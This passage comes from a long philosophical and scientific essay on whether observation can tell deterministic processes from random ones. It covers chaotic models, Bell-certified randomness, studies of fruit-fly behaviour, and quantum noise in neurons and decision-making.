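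Some claims of hardness relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, it said that the time needed to find yes-or-no values for variables that satisfy a set of logical conditions, or clauses, grows exponentially in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, so it can no longer support a claim that finding a seed must take exponential time. The refutation does not show that P equals NP, and it does not make any generator easier to break in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm behind the main result tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

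Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, is the natural candidate for a test of randomness that does not depend on guessing which formula someone used. A long sequence with a short program is not random in this sense, however irregular it looks. But no procedure can compute this length exactly for every sequence, as Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023) note in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*. Failing to find a short program therefore does not prove that none exists. Ordinary compression software detects only statistical regularities, so it cannot discover that a formula produces the digits of π.

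### Weather and billiards

Ordinary deterministic models in science can produce random-looking records even though, unlike pseudorandom generators, they are not designed to. The doubling map, for example, repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If the starting number is picked at random and an observer records only whether each number in the sequence is below one half, the record has exactly the statistics of fair coin tosses.

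Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, a handbook chapter, uses a toy model of the temperature in London, which Edward Lorenz first studied. If today's temperature is *m* degrees, between 0 and 30, tomorrow's is

T(m) = 4m(1 − m/30).

Starting from 10 degrees, the temperatures are 26.7, 11.9, 28.7, 5.1, 16.8, 29.6 and 1.7. Suppose a meteorologist's thermometer shows only which of eight bands the temperature is in. Each band can be followed by only two bands. After a day between about 9.3 and 15 degrees, for instance, the next is either between 25.6 and 28.9 or above 28.9, each half the time. A second model could replace the formula with a daily coin toss between the two permitted bands. Every sequence of readings would have exactly the same probability under both models, so no number of readings from this thermometer could be evidence for one over the other.

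More precise measurement may not show whether a process is determined or random, according to a theorem that the mathematicians Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss published in 1991. The theorem applies to a ball moving without friction on a billiard table with rounded obstacles, among other chaotic systems. For any degree of precision ε greater than zero, there is a random process whose possible histories match the ball's possible paths one to one, with the same probabilities, and each history stays within ε of its path except for a fraction of the time smaller than ε. This random process is semi-Markov, a kind that scientists often use. It stays in one of finitely many states for a fixed time, then moves to the next at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

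One first sets the precision of the observations, then chooses a random process that fits them at that precision. A finer camera might rule out that process, but another random process would fit its observations. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proved similar results for models in which time moves in steps, and Werndl (2011), in *On the observational equivalence of continuous-time deterministic and indeterministic descriptions*, extended them to continuous time.

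These results surprised people who knew the subject well. From the 1960s onwards, mathematicians found that many deterministic systems in science, including billiards, have positive Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how much new information observations of a system keep producing. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had expected this quantity to separate the two kinds of model, with zero entropy for the deterministic systems in science and positive entropy for those that could imitate random processes.

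Conversely, any random process has a deterministic model, in which the system's "state" is its entire history, past and future, and the law moves along that history one moment at a time. Werndl calls this a cheat and compares it to explaining that Fred died later because he was fatally wounded at noon. This objection resembles Gisin's complaint that determinism moves all the randomness back to the Big Bang. The billiard table is a better example because its deterministic model uses Newton's laws rather than this kind of construction.

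Ornstein and Weiss suggested that the philosophical distinction between a random process, such as a roulette wheel, and a system that obeys Newton's laws may be empty. Werndl rightly objects that the distinction remains even if no observation reveals it. The complete state has a single possible future in a deterministic model and several in a random one, and the consequence argument applies only to the deterministic model. Her results concern classical models, and she leaves open how they carry over to quantum mechanics.

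### Evidence that is not in the record

The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded from Ornstein's work that no evidence will ever refute either determinism or indeterminism, so people can comfortably believe either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a billiard ball's motion looks random only to someone who observes it badly. The sequence of positions is highly irregular if an observer notes every 30 seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in, but not if the observer uses two-centimetre squares and looks ten times a second.

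This is true, but it does not refute the theorem. A random process that stays within a centimetre of a billiard ball's path must also look regular over a tenth of a second. Its chance events have visible effects only over longer times, when the observer can't tell them from the effects of small differences in the ball's earlier position.

John Winnie offered a stronger argument for determinism in the 1990s. If every improvement in the instruments reveals finer detail, so that what looked like one state turns out to be several, then each stage has its own random model, but the whole series is what one would expect from a deterministic process. Werndl, in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, accepts this if precision has no limit even in principle, since any random model with finitely many states would eventually fail. But real instruments have limits, and if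 the process is random at a scale just below what they can detect, they will reveal ever finer detail down to that limit, just as they would if it were deterministic.

Werndl thinks other evidence can still decide between the deterministic and random models. Pigeon breeders' results are about artificial selection, yet they support Darwin's account of natural selection because one well-confirmed theory covers both. In the same way, the success of Newton's laws with planets and pendulums supports the Newtonian model of the billiard table. The random model that matches it has no such support, because it follows from no general theory and was constructed just to fit this table. If a well-confirmed theory implied the random model instead, the evidence would favour the random model.

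This is how scientists choose, and it gives good reason to treat the billiard model as deterministic at the scale where Newton's laws work. It helps much less with quantum mechanics, where the rivals are themselves general theories. Every success of quantum mechanics with atoms or lasers supports the standard theory, in which outcomes are a matter of chance, but it equally supports pilot-wave theory, which is deterministic, where the two make the same predictions. Physicists then have to choose on grounds such as simplicity and fit with relativity, and they disagree about these.

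Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, recommends believing only in what all the successful models share, such as the probabilities of different histories. Whether one attributes the actual history to the starting state or to later chance events would then be a choice of representation, much like a choice of coordinates. This is sensible advice about how confident to be. But Nolland allows that one of these accounts may still be the right one, and an incompatibilist's freedom would depend on which it is, whether or not anyone could find out.

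### Chance that looks like law

Regular behaviour does not prove that a process is determined, because large numbers of random events can also produce it. In standard quantum theory, nothing determines when a particular radium atom will decay. But in a gram of radium about 37 billion atoms decay every second, and chance makes this number vary by only about 190,000, or five parts in a million. Measured with most instruments, the sample would seem to follow a strict law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a lamp that comes on exactly 32 microseconds after someone closes the switch, every time, until the bulb fails. This used to count as evidence for determinism, but believers in quantum chance expect the same regularity because so many electrons are involved.

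The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle applied this mistaken inference to people. In 1857 he argued that human actions obey fixed laws, citing as one example that the proportion of people who posted letters without an address hardly changed from year to year. Suppose that each of 100 million letters posted in a year has an independent one in 10,000 chance of having no address. The yearly total will typically differ from 10,000 by about 100, or 1 per cent. Buckle's figures would therefore look much the same even if every lapse of memory were undetermined.

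A process can produce stable odds without being random. Werndl describes a wheel of fortune that obeys deterministic equations and has many narrow sections, alternately white and grey. A tiny increase in the initial speed is enough to change the result from white to grey, and a further one changes it back. Whatever a player's habits are, the range of speeds they use will normally include about as many that lead to white as to grey. The long-run frequency of each colour is therefore close to one half for nearly any player, even though the initial speed determines the result of every spin.

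### Random numbers with a certificate

The manufacturer of a box that is supposed to produce random numbers could instead have stored a long list of numbers in it and kept a copy. The buyer could not discover this by any test of the output, because the list could have come from real coin tosses.

Bell's theorem makes it possible to do better, with two boxes instead of one. The user keeps them apart, gives each of them one of two settings chosen at random, and records the results. Boxes that only read out stored answers cannot exceed the limit of 2 for the CHSH quantity S, because neither has information about the other's setting. If S is greater than 2, the results cannot all come from a stored list. Quantum theory also limits how well anyone could have predicted them. Someone who knows the settings and everything about how the boxes were made can guess a result from one box with a probability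 of at most

½ + ½√(2 − S²/4).

If a Bell test gives a CHSH value of S = 2, the maximum probability of guessing a result correctly is 1, so the results could be completely predictable. At the quantum maximum of S = 2√2, that probability falls to one half, the same as for a fair coin toss.

In 2010, Stefano Pironio and colleagues tested the method with two entangled ytterbium ions in traps about a metre apart. They measured S at 2.414 over 3,016 runs, which took about a month. At that value, the chance of guessing the outcome of a run correctly is at most about 87 per cent. After allowing for statistical error, they certified 42 new random bits with 99 per cent confidence. In 2018, a team in Boulder certified 1,024 bits using photons measured too far apart for a signal at the speed of light to link the two sides in time.

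This is a much stronger guarantee than a pseudorandom generator offers, because it does not depend on limited computing power. But the certificate has assumptions of its own:

- The settings are independent of the boxes' inner workings. The user therefore needs some randomness to begin with, and the method produces more of it rather than creating it from nothing.
- Neither box receives information about the other's setting. In the 2010 experiment, light had ample time to cross the metre between the traps, so Pironio and colleagues had to assume that the ions were not influencing each other.
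- No one has information that quantum theory says is unavailable.

The third assumption explains why the certificate does not refute determinism. In pilot-wave theory, the particles' positions and the two settings fix every result, through an influence that crosses the gap instantly. Nobody in a world in quantum equilibrium can learn enough about those positions to beat the limit on guessing, so the numbers are as secret as certified, even though they are determined. If superdeterminism is true, the first assumption fails and the certificate has no basis. The experiments certify that the results are unpredictable, but whether they are also undetermined depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

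### Flies in a white cylinder

A person's choices are like the output of the single box, because there is no second person whose entangled choices could provide a Bell test. Behavioural researchers therefore have only the record of behaviour to work with. The best-known attempt to use such a record to tell a determined process from a random one studied fruit flies.

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued each fly to a small copper hook and hung it inside an illuminated cylinder, where it flapped its wings but stayed in place. A meter measured the twisting force whenever the fly tried to turn. One group of 13 flies saw only uniform white. A second group could steer a cylinder with a single black stripe, and a third could steer one with an even pattern of dashes. Each fly flew for 30 minutes. Even the flies that saw only white kept making sudden turns left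 and right, although nothing around them changed.

The researchers wanted to know whether these turns were noise in a system that otherwise just responds to stimuli. They compared the intervals between turns with a series of random models:

1. In the simplest model, a turn is equally likely at every moment, as with radioactive decay. The flies had too many long intervals for this.
2. In the second model, the rate of turning itself varies at random. This produced enough long intervals, but shuffling them into a different order made little difference to the model's record. With the flies, shuffling destroyed a pattern, so the order was important.
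3. The third model used a cascade of random processes, each of which controlled the rate of the next. It could produce correlations over long times, but weaker ones than the flies showed.

Finally, Maye and colleagues tried to predict the later part of each record from the earlier part. Nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to their causes, did better than linear ones, slightly for the intervals and more so for the raw measurements of turning force. The team concluded that the turns came mainly from unstable nonlinear circuits in the fly's brain, with some noise added. Zenil and colleagues later reanalysed data on flies using their own measure of complexity, and also found that flies in a featureless environment do not behave at random.

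The evidence against the simple random models is convincing, but the evidence for the proposed nonlinear mechanism is weaker. Maye and colleagues built a computer model of it from three connected nonlinear units. They could adjust the model to turn like a real fly or to show the same sign of nonlinearity, but not both at once.

Maye and colleagues found more order in the record of the flies' behaviour than chance alone would produce. They call the behaviour "indeterministic", by which they mean that nobody could predict it exactly, and they say that the process behind it may well be deterministic. The study therefore gives no support to indeterminism, although newspapers and philosophers have sometimes cited it as evidence of free will in flies.

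### Brembs and the value of being unpredictable

Björn Brembs, a neurobiologist who took part in the study, developed an account of free will from it. In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), he argues that animals have evolved to vary their behaviour because predators exploit predictable prey. When a fish senses a disturbance on one side, it bends sharply and darts the other way. The tentacled snake triggers this reflex by twitching the rear part of its body, so that the fish darts into its mouth. A cockroach also flees a puff of air, but at a different angle each time, so predators cannot lie in wait for it.

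Brembs thinks brains contain circuits that produce such variation and control how much of it there is. He combines this with a two-stage model of free will like Doyle's, in which the variation supplies the options. On this view, free will is a matter of degree, and flies have a little of it.

This is a good explanation of why behaviour varies, but the benefit Brembs describes comes entirely from unpredictability. A snake has practically no chance of working out the seed of a pseudorandom number generator in a fish's brain, so natural selection would favour a determined source of variation as much as an undetermined one. Brembs bases his case against determinism on physics rather than on the behaviour of flies, and he agrees that nonlinear circuits would amplify tiny disturbances in the same way whether these were quantum events or ordinary thermal noise. He says that quantum chance must contribute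 something, since it is always present, but that nobody has enough data to say how much.

He also says that flies can behave differently in identical circumstances, and cites a 1967 experiment by the geneticist Seymour Benzer. When Benzer put flies in a tube with a light at one end, most ran towards it and some did not. He separated the two groups and tested them again, and the same percentage of each group ran towards the light. *Predictable or Not?*, a study of people's decisions about risk, draws on this result to argue that if genes and surroundings had determined each fly's choice, the flies that ran the first time should have run again.

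Benzer's remark is right as far as genes and surroundings go, but a fly also has an internal state that changes from minute to minute. The doubling map behaves like Benzer's flies. If the rule is applied once to a large number of points from the left half of the line, half of them land on the left and half on the right, and the same happens to points from the right half. Yet each point's exact position determines where it goes. Real flies are also less uniform than Benzer's remark suggests. *Collective action or individual choice* (Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues, 2021) describes flies in a T-shaped maze, of which about 70 per cent walk into the bright arm and 30 per cent into the dark one, and attributes these choices partly to lasting differences between individuals and partly to spontaneity.

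### What a record of someone's choices could show

Suppose a psychologist recorded every decision a woman made for ten years. The record could refute many specific claims, such as that her income and upbringing alone determine how she votes, or that her choices between tea and coffee are like independent tosses of a fair coin. People are bad at producing random sequences, as the players in the BIG Bell Test showed. The record could also put a lower limit on how predictable she is, since a forecast that works shows that her decisions follow some pattern.

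Observation could not put an upper limit on how predictable a person's decisions are. If the best available method forecasts 80 per cent of them, the other 20 per cent may depend on chance, on facts that nobody measured, or on something like a pseudorandom generator in the brain. To show that those decisions were undetermined, a psychologist would have to return the person to exactly the same state and see whether they chose differently, as God does with Alice in van Inwagen's thought experiment. Asking the same question twice would not achieve this, because the person would remember being asked before.

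If a scientist correctly predicted 1,000 of a person's decisions in a row, that would be strong evidence that chance rarely makes a difference to decisions like those, but it would not establish strict determinism. If each prediction had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of failing, a run of 1,000 successes would still occur about one time in twenty. No finite record of behaviour can exclude a small amount of chance. To learn whether chance affects what someone does, researchers have to examine what happens inside the brain.

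### Predicting one's own decision

A person generally cannot predict what she will decide, which is a reason to expect that, while she is deciding, it will seem to her that she could still go either way, even if her decision is determined. She might nevertheless take this experience as evidence, which no psychologist could record, that her decision is not determined.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, gave one of these reasons in a 1960 article in *Mind*. Suppose a woman's brain is deterministic, and a scientist has worked out from its present state that she will accept a job offer. If the scientist tells no one, the prediction will come true. But if the scientist tells her and she believes it, her brain changes, because her beliefs depend on the state of her brain. The calculation was about a brain without that belief, so it no longer applies.

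The scientist might try to allow for this by finding a prediction that will be correct if the person choosing believes it. But its truth would then depend on her believing it, so she would not necessarily be mistaken not to. MacKay concluded that, before she chooses, she is not unconditionally obliged to believe any complete prediction of her choice, even if the scientist can see that the choice is inevitable.

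The argument establishes less than MacKay hoped. It shows that a prediction cannot simply replace the woman's deliberation, but not that her choice is open in the sense that concerns van Inwagen, because the past and the laws still entail what she will do, including how she will react to anything the scientist says. A simple machine can have the same peculiarity. If a lamp is wired to come on when someone types "off" and to stay off when someone types "on", nobody can type in a correct prediction of what it will do, even though its behaviour is determined.

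In a 2012 paper called "A Turing test for free will", the physicist Seth Lloyd gave a more general argument that does not need a scientist. He used results from the theory of computation that go back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. The central idea is this:

1. Suppose that some program could predict what any decision-maker will choose, yes or no, and always finish before the decision-maker does.
2. Then one could build a decision-maker that runs this program on a description of itself and chooses the opposite of the answer it gets.
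3. The program's prediction about this decision-maker would be false.
4. So no such program is possible.

There is therefore no general shortcut to finding out what a decision-maker will choose. Sometimes the only way to find out is to go through the deliberation or something at least as long. This also applies to a person trying to predict her own choice. Every step in the argument is compatible with determinism, and the decision-maker in the second step could be an ordinary deterministic computer.

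The words "in general" matter because people can often predict their own actions. Nora knows the night before that she will almost certainly get up to drive her friend to the airport, and most people can predict that they won't jump out of the window. A faster computer could also predict a particular person's decision, as long as that person did not see the prediction. But someone who is undecided usually has no quicker way to learn what she will do than to make up her mind.

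The woman with the job offer will therefore experience her decision as open whether or not it is determined. An experience is evidence for indeterminism only if it is more likely when indeterminism is true, and Lloyd's argument gives a reason to expect this one in both cases. Brembs traces the feeling of freedom partly to our ability to behave variably, but a determined brain can produce variable behaviour too. A libertarian may reply that the experience is more than ignorance, because she feels a positive power to accept or refuse. She may well feel this, but to detect that her decision was undetermined, she would have to be aware of everything in her brain that might affect it, and introspection does not reveal all of that, even if it reveals her reasons and her hesitation.

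## Whether quantum chance reaches neurons and decisions

If quantum chance exists, it can affect what people do. Suppose a woman puts a weak radioactive source next to a Geiger counter and decides to walk home through the park if the counter clicks within ten seconds, and along the road if it doesn't. In standard quantum mechanics, nothing determines when an atom will decay, so nothing determines which way she walks. Anyone who accepts quantum chance but says human behaviour is deterministic has to make an exception for her, and for gamblers at an online casino that deals cards using a quantum random number generator.

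In this example, the counter amplifies the chance event outside her body. It is much less clear whether anything inside her does the same when she picks the park or the road on a whim.

### Seeing a single photon

The eye comes closest to a biological Geiger counter. A rod cell, which people use to see in dim light, can respond to a single photon, but for decades nobody knew whether a person could notice one. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues tested this in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), using a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into two. When a camera registered one of the pair, the team knew that the other had gone towards a volunteer's eye. Three men in their twenties sat in the dark for more than half an hour before each session and bit on a bar to keep their heads still. In each trial they heard two beeps 0.8 seconds apart, only one of which could come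 with a photon. They said which beep they thought had come with the photon and how confident they felt.

The men did 30,767 trials, of which 2,420 met the team's test for containing exactly one photon. They chose correctly in 51.6 per cent of those trials, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eighteen. When they felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time, which guessing would achieve only about one time in a thousand. The team estimated that only about 6 per cent of the photons produced a signal in the retina, so even someone who detected every signal and guessed on the other trials would score only 53 per cent.

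This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The clearest result comes from a minority of the trials, pooled across three people. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* also cites another experiment with a single-photon source, in which people noticed hardly any photons.

But the argument works even if no one can see a single photon. Experiments in the 1940s established that people in the dark can report flashes of about five to seven photons. In standard quantum theory, the number of photons the rods absorb from a faint flash is a matter of chance. If the average is six, the rods will absorb five or fewer from about 45 per cent of identical flashes. So if a volunteer needs six photons to see a flash, nothing determines whether she will see it, or whether she will press a button to say so.

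A photon of this light carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly 90 times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, which helps a rod distinguish it from the molecules' thermal motion. Most events inside the brain don't stand out from thermal motion this clearly.

### From channels to spikes

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike depends on ion channels, proteins in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms through when open. Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, describes recordings from single channels in small patches of membrane. The voltage across the membrane affects how likely a channel is to open, but exactly when it opens looks random, and attempts to explain the timing by deterministic chaos have failed.

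A cell has many channels, so much of this randomness averages out. If each channel is open half the time, independently of the others, then typically

- 50 ± 5 of 100 channels are open, a variation of 10 per cent
- 5,000 ± 50 of 10,000 are open, a variation of 1 per cent
- 500,000 ± 500 of a million are open, a variation of 0.1 per cent.

Even a small variation matters when the voltage is close to the threshold for a spike, because it can determine whether sodium channels open in an avalanche. Braun's best example is the sense organ that sharks use to detect electric fields. The voltage in its cells rises and falls rhythmically and only just reaches the threshold at each peak, so noise determines which peaks produce a spike. The intervals between spikes therefore cluster around one, two, three or more whole cycles.

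When a spike arrives at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it may or may not release a packet of chemical signal. Georgiev (2021), in *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will*, puts the probability of release at 0.35 for synapses in the cortex, so about two spikes in three transmit nothing at a given synapse. He treats release as certain in the pathways that bring in sensations and send commands to the muscles. Averaging over many cortical synapses also reduces the relative variation. A spike that reached 1,000 independent ones would trigger about 350 releases, give or take 15.

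### Whether thermal noise is quantum noise

Most neuroscientists describe the noise in ion channels and synapses as thermal. Braun points out that channel activity changes greatly with temperature, and concludes that the random motion of molecules is enough to explain it. Edge's *Free Will, Determinism, Quantum Theory and Statistical Fluctuations* likewise argues that the heat of the water in our bodies is a much greater source of randomness than quantum mechanics. *Indeterminism in Neurobiology* (Weber, 2005) concludes that a single molecular event could realistically change what a neural process does, but that it isn't clear whether such events are subject to quantum uncertainty. *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates* (Yurchenko, 2022) goes further and says that thermal noise is classical and so doesn't violate determinism.

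Braun and the Edge essay are right about the size of the disturbances, but size doesn't settle whether anything determined them. Heat supplies the energy that makes a channel open. The moment it opens depends on which water molecules hit it and from which directions, and these impacts depend on earlier collisions.

Albrecht and Phillips applied their formula for billiard balls to water at body temperature. The point at which two molecules collide is uncertain by about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, a little under half the radius of a molecule. One collision multiplies this uncertainty by 4.6, to about twice the radius, so quantum uncertainty already affects which molecule takes part in the next collision. Each molecule collides about once every trillionth of a second. The calculation is rough because water is not really a gas of hard balls, but even if the initial uncertainty were a thousand times smaller,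 five more collisions would be enough to bring it to the same size.

This is a good answer to Weber's doubt. Brain noise can be as large as thermal noise and still have a quantum origin. Yurchenko's point would hold if molecules obeyed classical physics exactly, or if pilot-wave theory were true, since the particles' starting positions would then determine every collision. But someone who accepts that radioactive decay is undetermined has little reason to think the timing of a channel's opening is determined.

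Albrecht and Phillips's estimate for a tossed coin is less convincing. Other researchers attribute the one-millisecond timing error in the nerves to fluctuations in the number of open channels. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that this error adds half a turn, but they assume that the coin makes about 640 turns a second. At 40 turns a second, which is closer to an ordinary toss, the error adds about 3 per cent of a turn and rarely changes the result. The channels may well be subject to quantum chance, but the coin would need other sources of variation.

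### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from the cortical area that handles whisker signals in living rats to test whether a small disturbance grows or dies away. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to, and a detectable rise in the firing rate nearby. If each of the 28 had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes at the next stage and about 22,000 at the one after. Inhibition must soon stop this growth, or the cortex would be constantly in seizure, but the detailed pattern of spikes will have changed. So if the first spike was undetermined, the pattern of spikes across many nearby neurons soon is too.

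London and colleagues calculate that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that these fluctuations carry no information. They infer that the cortex probably uses firing rates rather than the timing of individual spikes. This supports near-determinism, because a rate averages over many spikes. A computer model in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* fits this inference. A little added noise shifted the spikes noticeably but barely affected the accuracy of the network's output. Thirty times as much noise changed the pattern of spikes completely but reduced accuracy only modestly.

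Neurons may also be less noisy than they look. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that were touching objects with their whiskers, and accounted for the timing of each touch. Spike counts varied less than they would if spikes occurred independently at random, and often as little as is mathematically possible. (A neuron that averages half a spike per touch must vary, because it cannot fire half a spike.) *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* reports that single cortical neurons in a dish also respond very reliably to direct stimulation, and attributes most of the variability in living animals to the network around each neuron.

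Variability in neural firing need not involve chance. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons fire by a deterministic rule, yet their spikes look as irregular as random ones even when no noise enters the network. Irregular firing in a real brain is therefore poor evidence of quantum chance, because deterministic processes, such as pseudorandom number generators, can also produce irregular output.

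There is some evidence that a single neuron can affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* reports that rodents can detect the electrical stimulation of one cortical cell. But the experimenters made that cell fire a rapid burst of spikes, and the animals' task was to notice it. No experiment has traced a single undetermined event in an ion channel or synapse to an ordinary choice.

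### A head start for one option

Models of decision-making suggest how such a choice might work. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) describes a simulated network of 500 neurons that Rolls built with Gustavo Deco. It contains two groups of 40 neurons, one for each option. The neurons in each group excite one another, and the two groups compete through inhibitory neurons until one fires fast and the other is nearly silent.

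The network fired spontaneously for two seconds before both groups received equally strong inputs. Each option won about half the time. Rolls and Deco found that the winning group had tended to fire slightly faster before the inputs arrived, and from this difference they could predict the winner more than 68 per cent of the time. Random firing had given one option an advantage before the network reached a decision, and because the inputs were equal, that advantage often determined the outcome.

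Yurchenko objects that Rolls's probabilities may just express ignorance of a deterministic process. This is true of the simulation, which would behave the same way if its random spikes came from a pseudorandom generator. It would also be true of a brain if nothing undetermined affected its spikes. The model therefore shows how noise could settle a balanced choice, but not where the noise comes from. The simulated network is also very small. In a group of thousands of neurons, independent fluctuations would be smaller relative to the total, so the inputs would have to be more nearly equal for noise to settle the result.

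### When to press a button

Noise may also affect when people act. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to make a simple movement whenever they felt like it, and to note the time on a fast clock when they first felt the urge. A slow change in the brain's electrical activity, the readiness potential, began well before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides to move before the person does.

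Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explained the build-up differently. In their model, a level of activity *x* changes in each short interval Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise,

and the person moves when *x* crosses a threshold. *I* is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I/k*, just below the threshold, and the person would never move. Noise eventually carries it over.

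Researchers measure the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. According to the model, activity happened to be drifting upwards just before it crossed the threshold for each movement, so the average rises gradually even if no preparation had begun. Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and the same settings also reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential very closely.

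A second experiment tested a further prediction. If activity is always drifting, the fastest responses to a signal should come when it is already close to the threshold. In this experiment, people had to press the button as soon as they heard a click. As predicted, the build-up was larger before the clicks they answered fastest, although they could not have known that a click was coming.

Later work has complicated this picture. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, examined the model with noise that is correlated over time, as in real neural systems, and therefore partly predictable from its past. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain activity became more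 consistent from trial to trial before the self-chosen skips, and the model could reproduce this only if the noise decreased before the action. Self-initiated action may therefore involve a more orderly process than waiting for a random fluctuation. *Probing for intentions*, published in 2025, still describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested.

Even if the original model is right, noise affected only the timing of each button press. The volunteers had already decided, for reasons they could state, to take part and to press the button once in every trial.

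### The case for near-determinism

Ted Honderich defends a version of near-determinism partly from experience, saying he has "never known a single event to lack an explanation". Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, treats this as a generalisation that all large-scale events are determined because all the ones we have met were. The generalisation is weak. The click of a Geiger counter is a large-scale event, and if quantum chance is real, it is undetermined. Also, an explanation does not always reveal a determining cause.

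The argument from redundancy is much stronger. Pereboom, whom Potter and colleagues quote, describes the view that quantum events are so redundantly ordered that at the neural level "indeterminacy all but vanishes". Suppose 10,000 neurons vote on two options, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of voting for the better one. The better option gets 5,500 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 50, so the chance that it fails to get a majority is less than 1 in 10²², even though each vote is close to a coin toss.

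Dennett compares the brain to a robot built to resist noise. The robot's circuits treat any voltage near the top of their range as a 1 and any voltage near the bottom as a 0, so a small random disturbance doesn't change what it does. *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis* (Jedlicka, 2017) quotes Dennett as saying that most large objects are "oblivious to quantum effects". Natural selection would have favoured similarly robust brains, since an animal whose escape from a predator depended on one molecule would not live long. People do behave very reliably in many ways, such as remembering their own names and stopping at red lights.

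This argument shows that quantum chance rarely overturns a decision in which one option is clearly ahead, but it doesn't cover close decisions. If each of the 10,000 neurons is equally likely to favour either option, so is the majority, however many neurons are added. If each has a 50.5 per cent chance of favouring one option, the other still wins about one time in six. Dennett's robot would also need some way to choose between two equally good routes. Its designers could give it a fixed rule, such as always turning left, or a random number generator, and we couldn't tell which they had used from its resistance to noise.

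Averaging also works less well when neurons influence one another, because their fluctuations are no longer independent. Jedlicka argues that the brain may operate close to a critical point between order and disorder, where a disturbance in one neuron occasionally sets off an avalanche of activity. He quotes Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and well-known critic of quantum theories of the brain, as admitting that deterministic chaos might amplify quantum fluctuations until they affect choices. Jedlicka says direct evidence is missing.

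Balaguer finds no good evidence even for "virtual" determinism, the view that every large-scale situation has one overwhelmingly likely outcome. A near-determinist could reasonably make the weaker claim that *most* decisions have one, but even rare exceptions would add up. If chance settled one decision in 10,000, and a person made 100 decisions a day, it would settle three or four of them every year, and any of these could change the situations in which she made later decisions.

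### What decoherence removes

People sometimes give a quicker argument for near-determinism. The brain is warm and wet, so decoherence destroys its quantum superpositions almost at once. The brain is therefore a classical system, and classical systems are deterministic.

The mistake is in the last step. Suppose that a result can come about in two ways, with amplitudes *a* and *b*. If nothing in the surroundings records which way it happened, quantum mechanics gives the probability

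|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + an interference term.

Decoherence can make a result less predictable, because it removes the interference between paths but leaves the probability of each path. A photon that passes two half-silvered mirrors can reach either exit by two paths, whose amplitudes are ½ and ½ at one exit and ½ and −½ at the other. Adding and squaring these gives probabilities of 1 and 0, so the photon always leaves by the first exit. If a stray molecule records which path the photon took, the interference disappears and each exit has a probability of ¼ + ¼, or one half.

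Koch and his colleague Klaus Hepp are therefore right to say, in a passage Jedlicka quotes, that a neuron either fires at a given moment or doesn't, and is never in a superposition of the two. But this leaves open whether anything determined the firing, since a Geiger counter also either clicks or doesn't, whether or not anything determined the click.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark published the best-known calculation of how fast decoherence happens in the brain. He estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while the brain's processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Balaguer points out that Tegmark was arguing against the idea that the brain is a quantum computer, although others have taken the result to be a problem for free will. An undetermined choice doesn't need the interference that a quantum computer relies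 on, only a probability that is neither 0 nor 1.

### Theories of a quantum brain

Tegmark was attacking a theory developed by the mathematician Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. Penrose used Gödel's theorem, which concerns the limits of formal proof, to argue that mathematicians can understand things no computer could. To explain this, he proposed that gravity makes quantum states collapse in a way no computer could simulate. Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In their theory, quantum states spread across many microtubules, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

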